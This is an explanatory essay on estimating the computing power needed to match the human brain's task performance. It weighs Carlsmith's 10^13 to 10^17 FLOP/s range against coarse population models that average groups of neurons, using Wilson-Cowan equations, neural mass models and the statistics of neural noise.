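# Estimating the brain's computing power at below 10^13 FLOP/s with models that skip individual neurons and synapses

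## What a brain FLOP/s estimate measures and where 10^13 comes from

A brain FLOP/s estimate is a figure for the computing power that would be enough for a machine to do what a human brain can do. FLOP/s stands for floating point operations per second, which is the number of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions a computer performs each second on numbers in a format like scientific notation. FLOPs, without the slash, are the operations themselves. Most estimates start from a count of neurons or synapses, and most are 10^13 FLOP/s or more. A minority view is that these counts include too much detail, and that a model of whole groups of neurons could do the same tasks with less computing power.

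Carlsmith (2020) wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field that is very far from settled.

A V100 graphics processor cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so 10^13 FLOP/s is a tenth of one V100's maximum. The Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion and performed 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

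### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains roughly 10^11 neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches (dendrites) that receive signals from other neurons, and a long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon.

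The axon divides at its end, and each branch meets another cell at a synapse, usually across a narrow gap. A spike arriving there can release chemicals into the gap, which push the other cell's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of this push in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and many researchers treat them as the brain's main store of what it learns. A neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on average, so the whole brain has 10^14 to 10^15.

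### Enough for what?

Carlsmith's standard is task performance, which means producing the right outputs from given inputs by any internal process. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and refereeing a paper for *Nature* within a week. The standard does not cover consciousness or personal identity, except to the extent that someone defines them by inputs and outputs.

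He also assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create. In machine learning, creating it means training a system, which takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier he mentions uses about 10^10 FLOPs to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train. He further assumes enough memory and enough bandwidth to keep the processors busy. That assumption can fail badly in practice. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large brain simulation, could not store all 10,000 terabytes of its synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

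A given number of FLOP/s can be enough to match the brain and still be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. You can count its bricks and conclude that 100,000 are enough, but a bridge might need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, it is unclear what an "equivalent" number of bricks would mean, and he avoids talking about the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain for the same reason.

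So an estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s is compatible with a claim that 10^11 would be enough. Anyone making the lower claim has to describe a design that needs less computation and give some reason to think it would still perform the tasks. There may be less room to reduce the computation than the bridge comparison implies, though. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate that possibility.

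### Two sums that give 10^13

The 10^13 comes from what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method: estimate the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its task performance. (The functional method starts instead from an artificial system that already does the job of some part of the brain, and scales up.) His version concentrates on signals between cells. A process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only if it affects the signals which that neuron sends out. A model that reproduces the signalling of every relevant cell should therefore reproduce the brain's performance, even if it leaves out most of the chemistry. The budget has three terms:

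Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling mechanisms

Standard signalling is where the 10^13 arises, and it has two parts. One is the effect of spikes at synapses:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^13 FLOP/s

Carlsmith uses an average spike rate of 0.1 to 1 per second, which is low compared with the 10 or 100 that older estimates often assumed. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but energy limits the average. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they may favour the most active cells.

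The single FLOP is the addition of the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage when a spike arrives. When no spike arrives, the model does no computation. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would perform 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, at least 10,000 times the total just given, without modeling the synapse any more realistically. Existing neural network software wastes computation multiplying by zero in this way, but Carlsmith regards that as an engineering problem, not a requirement of the brain's tasks.

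The other part is the rule by which each neuron turns its summed input into an output. The cheapest candidate is the ReLU, a function common in artificial neural networks, which passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Applied every 10 milliseconds, it gives:

10^11 neurons × 100 steps per second × 1 FLOP per step = 10^13 FLOP/s

The 10 milliseconds is a ballpark figure; one neural network model of the retina uses that resolution.

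The agreement between the two sums doesn't confirm the estimate, because they cover different jobs in the same model. Strictly, they should be added, which gives 2 × 10^13, but a factor of two doesn't matter at this level of precision. They match because the brain has 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, while the model updates each neuron 1,000 times as often as a spike reaches each synapse (100 times a second against 0.1). They would not match if the model used a different time step.

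### How the range reaches 10^17

The top of Carlsmith's range uses the same two calculations with higher inputs. For synapses, he multiplies 10^15 synapses by one spike per second and 100 FLOPs per spike, which gives 10^17 FLOP/s. The 100 FLOPs are partly a safety margin. A spike's effect at a real synapse rises and decays over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate allowed 40 FLOPs per spike to model this. Two of the experts consulted thought that a model could summarise this time course with little computation or leave it out.

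The firing rule has a much wider spread, because neuroscientists use models of very different complexity. Izhikevich's spiking model has two equations per neuron and reproduces many known firing patterns. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic from the 1950s, tracks the flow of different ions through the membrane. At the far end, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network in 2020 to predict the output of a very detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. These are the costs Carlsmith works out when every neuron in the brain gets the same model:

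| Model of one neuron's firing | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, single compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 10^7 | 1 ms | about 10^21 |

He uses no model more detailed than Hodgkin–Huxley, which he already considers more detailed than necessary, and gives the 10^21 figure little weight. The network behind that figure predicts individual spikes and voltages very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require, and its makers thought a smaller one could probably work as well. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the detailed simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

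Dendrites can combine inputs in non-linear ways before anything reaches the cell body, which is the worry behind the Beniaguev result. Dario Amodei, another technical advisor, argued that modeling this need not take much more compute. If each addition takes one FLOP and each non-linear step takes ten, a neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear step needs 1,010 FLOPs. If the neuron instead has ten dendritic branches, each of which sums 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear step before the cell body combines the ten results, the total is 1,120. Because dendrites form a branching tree, there cannot be more such steps than inputs, which caps the increase at a factor of about 11. This argument works well for a model that processes every input at every time step. It works less well for a model that processes inputs only when spikes arrive, since the non-linear steps might still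 need computing all the time. Carlsmith acknowledges that 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could then raise the compute needed a hundredfold or more. He considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much compute it takes to model firing.

He argues that the remaining two terms, learning and other signalling mechanisms, add less. Learning by gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, takes about twice as much compute as running a network without learning, and many of the biological changes involved in learning are slow or rare compared with spikes. The compute needed for learning is still a significant source of uncertainty because there is no agreed model of how the brain learns. Other signalling mechanisms, such as hormone-like chemicals that diffuse between cells, direct electrical connections and the non-neuronal cells known as glia, tend to be slower, less precise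 or less common than spikes, so he expects them to add little to the total even where they matter to behaviour.

Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's task performance, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. These probabilities are subjective, and he notes that his choice of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low requirements.

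Older estimates provide little independent check because most use the method above, multiplying synapses by a firing rate, and would share any error in it. Their results range from about 10^12 to 10^17 FLOP/s, mainly because they use different counts and rates. In 1996 Freitas arrived at about one teraflop (10^12 FLOP/s), below the usual floor. He took 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes per second, treated the result as 10^14 bits per second, and divided by the 64 bits in a supercomputer's word. That is still a per-synapse estimate, made low by a small neuron count and a favourable conversion of units, and it includes no argument that a model could skip neurons.

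Expert opinion is hard to use as well, because much of it depends on where experts place the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full biological complexity and ask for evidence that any given simplification is safe. Neither side can settle the matter yet. Even for the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and whose connections have been mapped since 1986, nobody had built a simulation as of 2020 that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

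### Why emulation is a stricter goal

Some of the higher estimates are for emulating a brain, which is a different goal. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the author's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that is missing from the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

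Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computation needed for two models. The simple one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, in which a single voltage accumulates input, leaks away over time, and resets after a spike. The "moderately complex" one divides each neuron into five linked compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley dynamics, and lets synapses strengthen or weaken over short periods. For a mouse, these models need between 0.3 million and 4 million FLOP/s per neuron and around 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10^14 FLOP/s) for the whole brain, which is ten times the low end of Carlsmith's range for a human. Multiplying the same per-neuron figures by 10^11 human neurons would give 3 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but this scaling is rough because it ignores differences in the number of synapses per neuron. They expect that emulating a human brain would take a large computing cluster, but no larger than the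 largest ones AI companies operate.

A simulation's update schedule affects its FLOP/s about as much as the choice of neuron model. When Zanichelli and colleagues update synapses only as spikes arrive, instead of every 0.1 milliseconds, their totals fall by several orders of magnitude. The synaptic sum stays at 10^13 FLOP/s because it also counts synapse updates only when spikes arrive.

Emulation is the wrong test of whether a model can skip individual neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the original, so a model of neuron groups fails by definition, however well it writes code or referees papers. An emulation would be useful for testing treatments for brain disease or preserving a particular person's memories, but matching the brain's task performance doesn't require one. The emulation figures also don't give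 a safe upper limit on the computing power needed to match that performance, because neither version includes long-term changes at synapses. Without those changes, neither could form new memories, and Carlsmith's standard includes learning new tasks because human brains can do so.

### Going below 10^13

There is little left to trim in the two sums that give 10^13. The synapse count, the firing rate and the cost per spike are each at the low end of their plausible range, and a neuron model can hardly get simpler than one operation per step. A substantially lower estimate usually needs a different kind of argument, and there are four main ones:

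- Individual neurons are noisy and many carry overlapping information, so a model might track the average of a group and lose nothing that matters.
- The joint activity of many neurons often follows a much smaller number of independent variables, and a model might compute those variables directly.
- If someone estimated the power of an ordinary computer by counting the activity of its small parts, as the mechanistic method does for the brain, the answer could come out well above the computer's actual FLOP/s.
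- Evolution built the brain under limits on volume, energy, growth and the speed of its components, and could not start again from scratch, so an engineer free of those limits might find a cheaper design.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's (2020) summary of his findings, lists these four as considerations that might point below 10^13. Overall, he finds the case that less computing power than his 10^13 to 10^17 range would be enough more compelling than the case that more is needed, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is strictly required. But he attaches no figure to any of the four. People mostly offer them as reasons to lower an existing estimate and seldom use them to calculate a new one. That would require specifying what the model computes in place of neurons and synapses, how many of those units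 there are, and how many operations each one requires.

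## Choose a coarse model and count its operations

A coarse model replaces a group of neurons with a few numbers, such as the group's average firing rate. To estimate how much computing power the model would need, you decide how big the groups are, how many numbers describe each group, and how much arithmetic each update takes. Neuroscientists have used models like this since at least the 1970s, mostly to explain brain rhythms and brain scans. They weren't trying to do what brains do with less computation, which limits how much we can rely on the resulting figures.

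### Wilson and Cowan's equations

In 1972 Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan described a patch of cortex with two variables. E is the proportion of its excitatory neurons (the ones that push other neurons towards firing) that fire per unit of time. I is the same proportion for its inhibitory neurons, which push other neurons away from firing. In their usual form the equations are:

τₑ dE/dt = −E + (1 − rₑE) Sₑ(c₁E − c₂I + P)

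τᵢ dI/dt = −I + (1 − rᵢI) Sᵢ(c₃E − c₄I + Q)

The terms of the first equation work like this:

- dE/dt is how fast E is changing. The constant τₑ, typically around 10 milliseconds, sets how quickly the patch responds.
- −E makes the activity die away when nothing sustains it.
- c₁E − c₂I + P is the average input to an excitatory neuron: excitation from inside the patch, minus inhibition from inside the patch, plus whatever arrives from outside.
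- Sₑ converts that input into the proportion of neurons it would cause to fire. It is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat for weak input, steep in the middle and flat again for strong input, because some neurons need more of a push than others.
- (1 − rₑE) is the proportion of neurons available to fire. A neuron that has just fired can't fire again for a short time, the refractory period rₑ, so a very active patch has fewer neurons in reserve.

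The second equation does the same for the inhibitory neurons, with its own constants and its own outside input Q.

Averaging removes a lot of detail. If a patch has 10,000 neurons, and each receives 1,000 synapses from its neighbours, the patch has 10 million synaptic weights, which the equations replace with the four numbers c₁ to c₄. The equations also leave out which neurons fired and exactly when. Wilson and Cowan showed that the pair of equations can still settle at a steady level, stay at either of two levels depending on what happened earlier, or oscillate. The oscillation arises because excitation increases inhibition, which suppresses the excitation and then fades itself.

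For very simple neurons, the averaging loses no accuracy. *Towards a theory of cortical columns* (Schwalger, Deger and Gerstner, 2016) considers neurons that all connect to one another and are affected by their past spikes only through a fixed refractory period. The expected activity is then exactly the rate that the input would produce, multiplied by the proportion of neurons not in their refractory period. Wilson and Cowan had derived this relation for an infinitely large population. The factor 1 − rₑE approximates the non-refractory proportion if activity changes little within one refractory period. Real neurons are affected by their past spikes for longer than this, and they don't all connect to one another.

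Updating E once takes about 25 operations. Adding up the inputs takes four, computing the S-shaped curve takes about 14, and the remaining steps take about six. Ten of the 14 are for an exponential, the number Izhikevich assumed when he counted the operations in single-neuron models.

### Neural mass models of whole regions

Neural mass models apply the same idea to larger pieces of tissue. They use one or a few variables to represent a cortical column (a vertical block of cortex with tens of thousands of neurons) or an entire brain region.

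The Virtual Brain, a well-known open-source simulator, divides the brain into regions and gives each one a neural mass model, such as Wilson and Cowan's equations. It often uses around 100 regions, so each stands for about a billion neurons. Diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of nerve fibres, supplies the strength of the connection between each pair of regions, and the length of a bundle determines the signal delay. The software then converts the simulated activity into the signals that scalp electrodes (EEG) or a scanner that tracks blood flow (fMRI) would pick up.

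Researchers usually judge a model like this by whether its rhythms have realistic frequencies and whether activity in pairs of regions rises and falls together as it does in a real scan. These tests are fairly loose, since a model can pass them without containing any information about what the person in the scanner was seeing or thinking.

Schwalger and colleagues call neural mass models successful but heuristic, because there is no systematic link between them and the behaviour of single neurons. A modeller can choose constants that make steady activity match a detailed simulation, but the model still responds incorrectly to a sudden change in input. Modellers also either leave out random fluctuations or add them by hand. Neither fault matters much for fitting data from a slow scan. They might matter more in a machine that has to react to what it sees and hears, although it wouldn't need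 to copy the brain's reactions millisecond by millisecond.

### Population equations derived from spiking neurons

Schwalger and colleagues wanted population equations that follow from a model of single neurons, with no constants left to tune. Their neurons have a voltage and a threshold. The threshold moves after each spike and then relaxes, and the chance of firing rises exponentially with the voltage relative to the threshold. Models of this type predict the spikes of real cortical neurons accurately when experimenters inject a fluctuating current into the cell. From there, the derivation has three steps:

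1. Replace random wiring with uniform wiring. If each neuron receives connections from a random 20% of a population, connect it to the whole population at a fifth of the strength. Every neuron in a group then gets the same input.
2. Remember only each neuron's last spike, and let the group's average history stand in for the earlier ones. Neurons that last fired at the same moment are now interchangeable.
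3. Track what proportion of the group last fired at each past moment, calculate how many spikes to expect next, and draw the actual number at random from a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events.

The model includes the random draw because the groups are small. A cortical column contains only about 50 to 2,000 neurons of any one type. If 1,000 neurons each fire once a second on average, a 10-millisecond step contains about 10 spikes, but the count typically varies by about three either way. A chance burst also leaves fewer neurons ready to fire, so activity dips afterwards. The equations include a correction for this.

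The main demonstration is a model column of about 80,000 neurons in eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers. Simulating 10 seconds of activity neuron by neuron took 13.5 minutes. The population equations took 6.6 seconds on the same machine, about 120 times faster.

Both versions are random, so only their statistics can match. Schwalger and colleagues mainly compare power spectra, which show how strong the fluctuations are at each frequency. They find good agreement for unconnected neurons, neurons whose firing slows under constant input, networks in which each neuron receives input from only 5% of the others, and fully connected networks with as few as five neurons. Agreement is worse for neurons that fire in bursts, where the population equations produce roughly the right spectrum but fluctuations that are too large. The equations fail when a network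 is both small and sparsely connected, and they can deviate from the detailed simulation when individual synapses are strong.

Another test uses a network in which two excitatory populations compete through a shared inhibitory one. Activity switches at random between the two, as perception does when someone looks at an ambiguous picture, and the population equations reproduce the switching. This is harder than matching a rhythm because the timing of the switches depends sensitively on the noise.

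These results are better than neural mass models can offer, but they apply to networks in which the neurons within each population are alike and randomly connected. The wiring of a brain that has learned something is far from random, and whether averaging still works in that case is a separate question.

The speed-up was also only a factor of 120, even though the eight populations contain 10,000 neurons each on average. This is probably because the accurate equations require updating a whole list of past firing times for each population at every step, rather than one or two numbers. If the same factor applied to the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith gives for running Izhikevich's neuron model across the whole brain, the result would be about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, just under 10^13. This is only a rough indication, because running time is a poor proxy for operations and Schwalger and colleagues did not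 try to compare performance systematically.

### The cost formula

A rough formula covers models of all these sizes:

FLOP/s = populations × variables per population × (local operations + 2 × inputs per variable) × steps per second

Local operations are the arithmetic a variable needs apart from collecting its inputs, such as the S-shaped curve. Each input costs two operations, one to multiply it by the strength of the connection and one to add it to the total. Here are three budgets, with illustrative inputs:

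| | 100 regions | 10^7 populations | 10^8 populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per population | 10^9 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Variables per population | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Local operations per variable | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Inputs per variable | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Steps per second | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 5 × 10^8 | 2.5 × 10^12 | about 2 × 10^14 |

For the middle column, the sum is 10^7 × 10 × (50 + 2 × 100) × 100 = 2.5 × 10^12.

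None of these inputs is a measurement of what the brain's tasks require. Fifty local operations is about twice the count for Wilson and Cowan's equations, which allows for a more complicated model. Ten variables is a placeholder that recordings of neural activity can help check. A hundred steps per second matches the 10-millisecond step in Carlsmith's lowest compute estimate for neurons. The region model uses much shorter steps to simulate fast rhythms and transmission delays accurately.

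Of the three budgets, only the middle one looks like a serious low estimate, and it is not very far below 10^13 FLOP/s. Each population takes 250,000 FLOP/s to simulate, so 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for 4 × 10^7 populations. With 10^11 neurons in total, that is 2,500 neurons per population. If populations have to be smaller than about 2,500 neurons, the estimate is no longer below 10^13 FLOP/s, even if nothing else changes.

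Other numbers would probably change too, though. Smaller groups are more specialised and may need to distinguish among more sources of input, so the right-hand budget has 1,000 inputs per variable. With that many inputs, each group requires about 2 million FLOP/s, and the total stays under 10^13 FLOP/s only if the groups have more than about 20,000 neurons. Shorter time steps also raise the total. Schwalger and colleagues calculate the activity of their model column every half a millisecond, or 2,000 times per second. With 2,000 steps per second instead of 100, the middle budget rises to 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

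The total depends on group size, inputs and time step, none of which is known precisely. Plausible changes to any of them can move the middle budget across the 10^13 FLOP/s line.

### Why averaging can cost more

The right-hand budget treats 1,000 neurons as one unit, yet it is 20 times higher than an estimate that counts every synapse, because the synaptic estimate uses a very low firing rate.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, give a formula for simulating spiking neurons in fixed time steps, following earlier work by Brette and colleagues. The cost per second of brain activity is the sum of two terms:

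- cost of updating a neuron × number of neurons ÷ length of a step
- cost of delivering a spike × firing rate × number of neurons × synapses per neuron

Carlsmith's two figures of 10^13 FLOP/s are these two terms, counting one FLOP for each update and each delivery. At 0.1 spikes per second, each synapse requires an operation only once every 10 seconds on average.

A coarse model doesn't have this advantage, because its units exchange firing rates instead of spikes, and a rate has a value at every step. Each connection therefore needs 2 FLOPs × 100 steps per second = 200 FLOP/s, compared with 0.1 FLOP/s for a synapse in Carlsmith's low estimate. A coarse connection saves computation only if it replaces more than 2,000 synapses.

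If the brain has 10^14 synapses, the middle budget passes this test comfortably, because each of its 10^10 connections replaces 10,000 synapses. Each of the 10^12 connections in the right-hand budget replaces only 100, so that budget takes more computation than modeling the synapses individually.

A synapse model can skip steps in which nothing happens, but a coarse model rarely can. At 0.1 spikes per second, a synapse receives a spike in only one 10-millisecond step out of every 1,000. A population of 10,000 neurons with the same average rate produces about 10 spikes in every step, so it is hardly ever silent. A program could instead send a message only when a population's rate has changed by more than some amount. This might save a lot of computation when activity is steady, but very little during a demanding task.

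Another option is to model each group of neurons as one big neuron that sends spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2007 estimate by Johansson and Lansner for a model whose units are minicolumns, narrow columns of cortex with roughly 100 neurons each. Johansson and Lansner concluded that a Blue Gene/L, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time, could run a cortex the size of a macaque's in real time. A macaque's brain has about 14% as many synapses as a human's. It's hard to turn this into a FLOP/s figure for the human brain, because communication between processors often limits such simulations more than arithmetic does, but a model that needs a supercomputer for a macaque may still take a lot of computation.

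### The population level in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's report, which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, sorts possible brain models into 11 levels of detail, from abstract computational modules down to quantum interactions. Level 3, the "analog network population model", is the closest to the models in this section. It represents neurons or groups of neurons by their average activity over time.

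For a human brain they give this level 10^8 populations and 10^13 connections, with one FLOP per connection and 100 steps per second:

10^13 × 1 × 100 = 10^15 FLOP/s

The roadmap's population-level estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is 1,000 times lower than its estimate of 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, but still 100 times higher than 10^13. Getting an estimate below 10^13 from the population-level model requires changing its inputs.

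The figure is also about five times the right-hand budget, although both have 10^8 populations of 1,000 neurons. The roadmap assumes 100,000 connections per population and one FLOP per connection, while the budget assumes 10,000 connections and two FLOPs for each. You would have to cut the roadmap's connections to 1,000 per population to bring its total down to 10^13 without changing anything else. Sandberg and Bostrom call their numbers order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", so 100,000 isn't a firm figure, but there is no particular reason to prefer 1,000 unless someone can show that a model with so few connections still works.

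Few people at the workshop favoured such coarse models. In an informal poll, the consensus was that whole brain emulation would need something between level 4 (spiking neurons) and level 6 (which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside cells), though two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. One participant, John Fiala, thought at least level 4 was necessary to capture what is specific to an individual brain. These opinions are weak evidence against a coarse model that only has to do the same jobs as a brain, because they are about emulation and come from a small group of invited experts.

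### Whether a cheap model can do the work

The region model's estimate of 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s is suspiciously low. One V100 graphics processor has enough raw speed to run 200,000 of these models at once. A model of this kind can produce realistic-looking brain rhythms, and researchers can fit it to an individual's scans. But it can't review a paper or write code, and no region model is known to perform anything like the range of tasks that a brain does. The 20,000 connections in this example also leave very little room to store what a person knows.

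The main problem with using coarse models to argue for a low figure is that they may not be able to perform the brain's tasks. Counting a model's operations gives the compute needed to imitate brain activity at that level of detail, which is an estimate of the compute needed for the brain's tasks only if the model can do them. Carlsmith similarly warns that his own method could easily give too low an estimate if you choose a level of description without knowing whether a model at that level could perform the tasks.

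The term for local operations is the difficult one in the formula. If the unit is a whole region, that term has to cover everything the region does. Fifty operations are enough to make a variable rise and fall realistically, but not to recognise a face. For level 2 of their roadmap, which models connected brain regions, Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^5 regions and 10^7 connections, but they avoid undercounting by entering question marks for operations and total FLOP/s.

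Assuming two variables per region, 50 local operations and 100 steps per second, the total is 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s. But each region at this level contains about a million neurons, and it could use a million operations per step before the total reached 10^13. Nobody knows whether reproducing what a region does takes 50 operations per step or many more than a million, so the calculation is very weak evidence of how much computing power is enough.

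Sandberg and Bostrom also point out that coarse models require more understanding. A modeller working neuron by neuron can in principle copy the parts and their connections without knowing what the circuit is for, but someone who replaces a region with a module has to know what the region computes. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the functions of brain areas to be very complicated. Coarse models need less computation partly because the modeller is supposed to have already worked out these functions.

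Units with firing rates may still be able to perform useful tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom compare their population level to artificial neural networks, whose units are at least as simple as Wilson and Cowan's and which perform tasks after training. Training gives these networks large numbers of connections with strengths fitted to the task, whereas the connections in a region model come from the thickness of fibre bundles in a scan. A FLOP/s estimate depends on how many units and fitted connections would match a brain, and fitting a model to EEG rhythms doesn't determine that.

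The task-performing brain simulations that Carlsmith mentions are too detailed to count as coarse models. Chris Eliasmith, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, runs simulations that recognise numbers and predict number sequences. These simulations model each neuron individually as a simplified spiking neuron, typically with a time step of one millisecond.

The middle budget, with 10^7 populations, is more credible than the region budget because its model keeps far more of the brain's internal structure, but that model is still hypothetical. A working network of such populations that learned even one demanding task, at around 250,000 FLOP/s per population, would be much better evidence for a figure below 10^13 FLOP/s than another close match to a brain scan.

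## Test whether groups of neurons can be averaged

Schwalger and colleagues' population equations work when the neurons in each group are alike and randomly connected. In a brain that has learned something, averaging a group is safe only if its neurons still do much the same job. The main reason to expect that they do is that a single neuron is noisy, so the brain may use many neurons to represent one quantity, such as the speed of a moving object. A digital computer makes almost no errors, so it could store the speed as one number without simulating the individual neurons.

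Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at Caltech who studies the retina, made this argument to Carlsmith in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019). He said that synapses, unlike silicon, are noisy, and that the brain probably uses huge numbers of neurons for the same variable because one neuron couldn't represent it robustly. Even in the retina, he thought a modeller could probably describe whole populations of cells instead of simulating each one. But he didn't say how much computation this would save. For the whole brain, he suggested multiplying the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive, which is the method behind the 10^13 figure.

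The brain might also need extra neurons for learning. Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suggested in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* (2020) that having all its neurons and synapses may make the brain more likely to find a solution while it learns, and that a much smaller system might be enough afterwards. The smaller system would save less computation in a machine that has to keep learning new tasks, as Carlsmith's standard requires.

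### How noisy neurons are

*Noise in the Nervous System* (Faisal, Selen and Wolpert, 2008) reviews the sources of neural noise. Some noise enters through the senses, because photons and odour molecules arrive at random. More arises inside cells, because the channels in a neuron's membrane are single molecules that heat can push open or closed, and because synapses release their chemicals in packets, so a spike may release one packet, several or none. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks synaptic noise first and channel noise second. Faisal and colleagues describe averaging over a population as one way nervous systems cope with noise.

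If an experimenter shows an animal the same picture 20 times, the number of spikes a neuron in its cortex fires will usually vary between showings. The variance of this count is often about equal to its mean, as it would be if the spikes came at random. For a neuron that averages four spikes, the count then typically varies by about two in either direction.

Some of this variation may be information that the experimenter hasn't identified, a problem that *Identification of interacting neural populations* sums up as "Today's noise is tomorrow's signal". For example, small eye movements change what reaches the retina, and attention and arousal change from one trial to the next.

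Neurons are much more reliable when experimenters control their input. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* points out that a neuron outside the brain, given the same fluctuating current repeatedly, fires at the same moments to within a millisecond. Synapses add noise in a living brain, but most of it probably averages out because each neuron adds up inputs from many synapses. To the extent that this is true, the brain has less need for duplicate neurons.

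Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in barrel cortex, the area that handles whisker touch, while mice touched an object with their whiskers. They also tracked the whisker movements. More than 70% of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch. The spike counts varied less than random firing would predict, and often as little as whole-number counts can.

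These neurons are close to the sensory input, and neurons further in may be noisier. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* describes a detailed simulation of rat cortex that includes random neurotransmitter release at synapses. Runs with identical starting conditions soon showed very different activity, but input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, could still produce spikes at reliable times. So cortical activity may be noisy without a stimulus but fairly precise just after one.

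### How much averaging helps

Suppose each of n neurons has a firing rate equal to the quantity of interest plus some noise. The noise has variance σ² in every neuron, and any two neurons' noise has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum is n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances, each of them ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

The first term shrinks as the group grows and the second doesn't. If the noise is independent, averaging can remove nearly all of it. If the neurons share some noise, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many neurons there are. The table gives the variance of the average as a multiple of σ²:

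| Neurons averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

With a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 neurons reduces the variance to 0.109σ², and averaging 10,000 reduces it only to about 0.1σ². Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome measured an average correlation of about 0.12 in monkey visual cortex in 1994. Ecker and colleagues found values nearer 0.01 in 2010, and with correlations that low, averaging groups of up to about 1,000 neurons is worthwhile.

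Shadlen and Newsome used this kind of reasoning in 1998 to propose that cortex represents quantities as firing rates in groups of 50 to 100 neurons. In their model, each neuron receives hundreds of excitatory inputs between one spike and the next, nearly balanced by inhibition. Its voltage fluctuates until it happens to reach the threshold, so the timing of its spikes contains almost no information about the timing of its inputs. The spikes can convey only a firing rate, and a single neuron gives a poor estimate of a rate in a short time. Shadlen and Newsome calculated that 100 neurons give a reliable estimate in 10 to 50 milliseconds.

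Groups of this size are too small to bring the estimate below 10^13 FLOP/s. In the middle budget of the previous section, each variable takes 25,000 FLOP/s, so 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for 4 × 10^8 variables, or one for every 250 neurons. One variable for every 100 neurons takes 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and one for every 50 takes 5 × 10^13. With groups of 100, the total falls below 10^13 only if each variable has fewer than 25 inputs instead of 100. A lower estimate therefore needs more than noise reduction. For instance, many groups might also vary together, so that a few variables describe them all.

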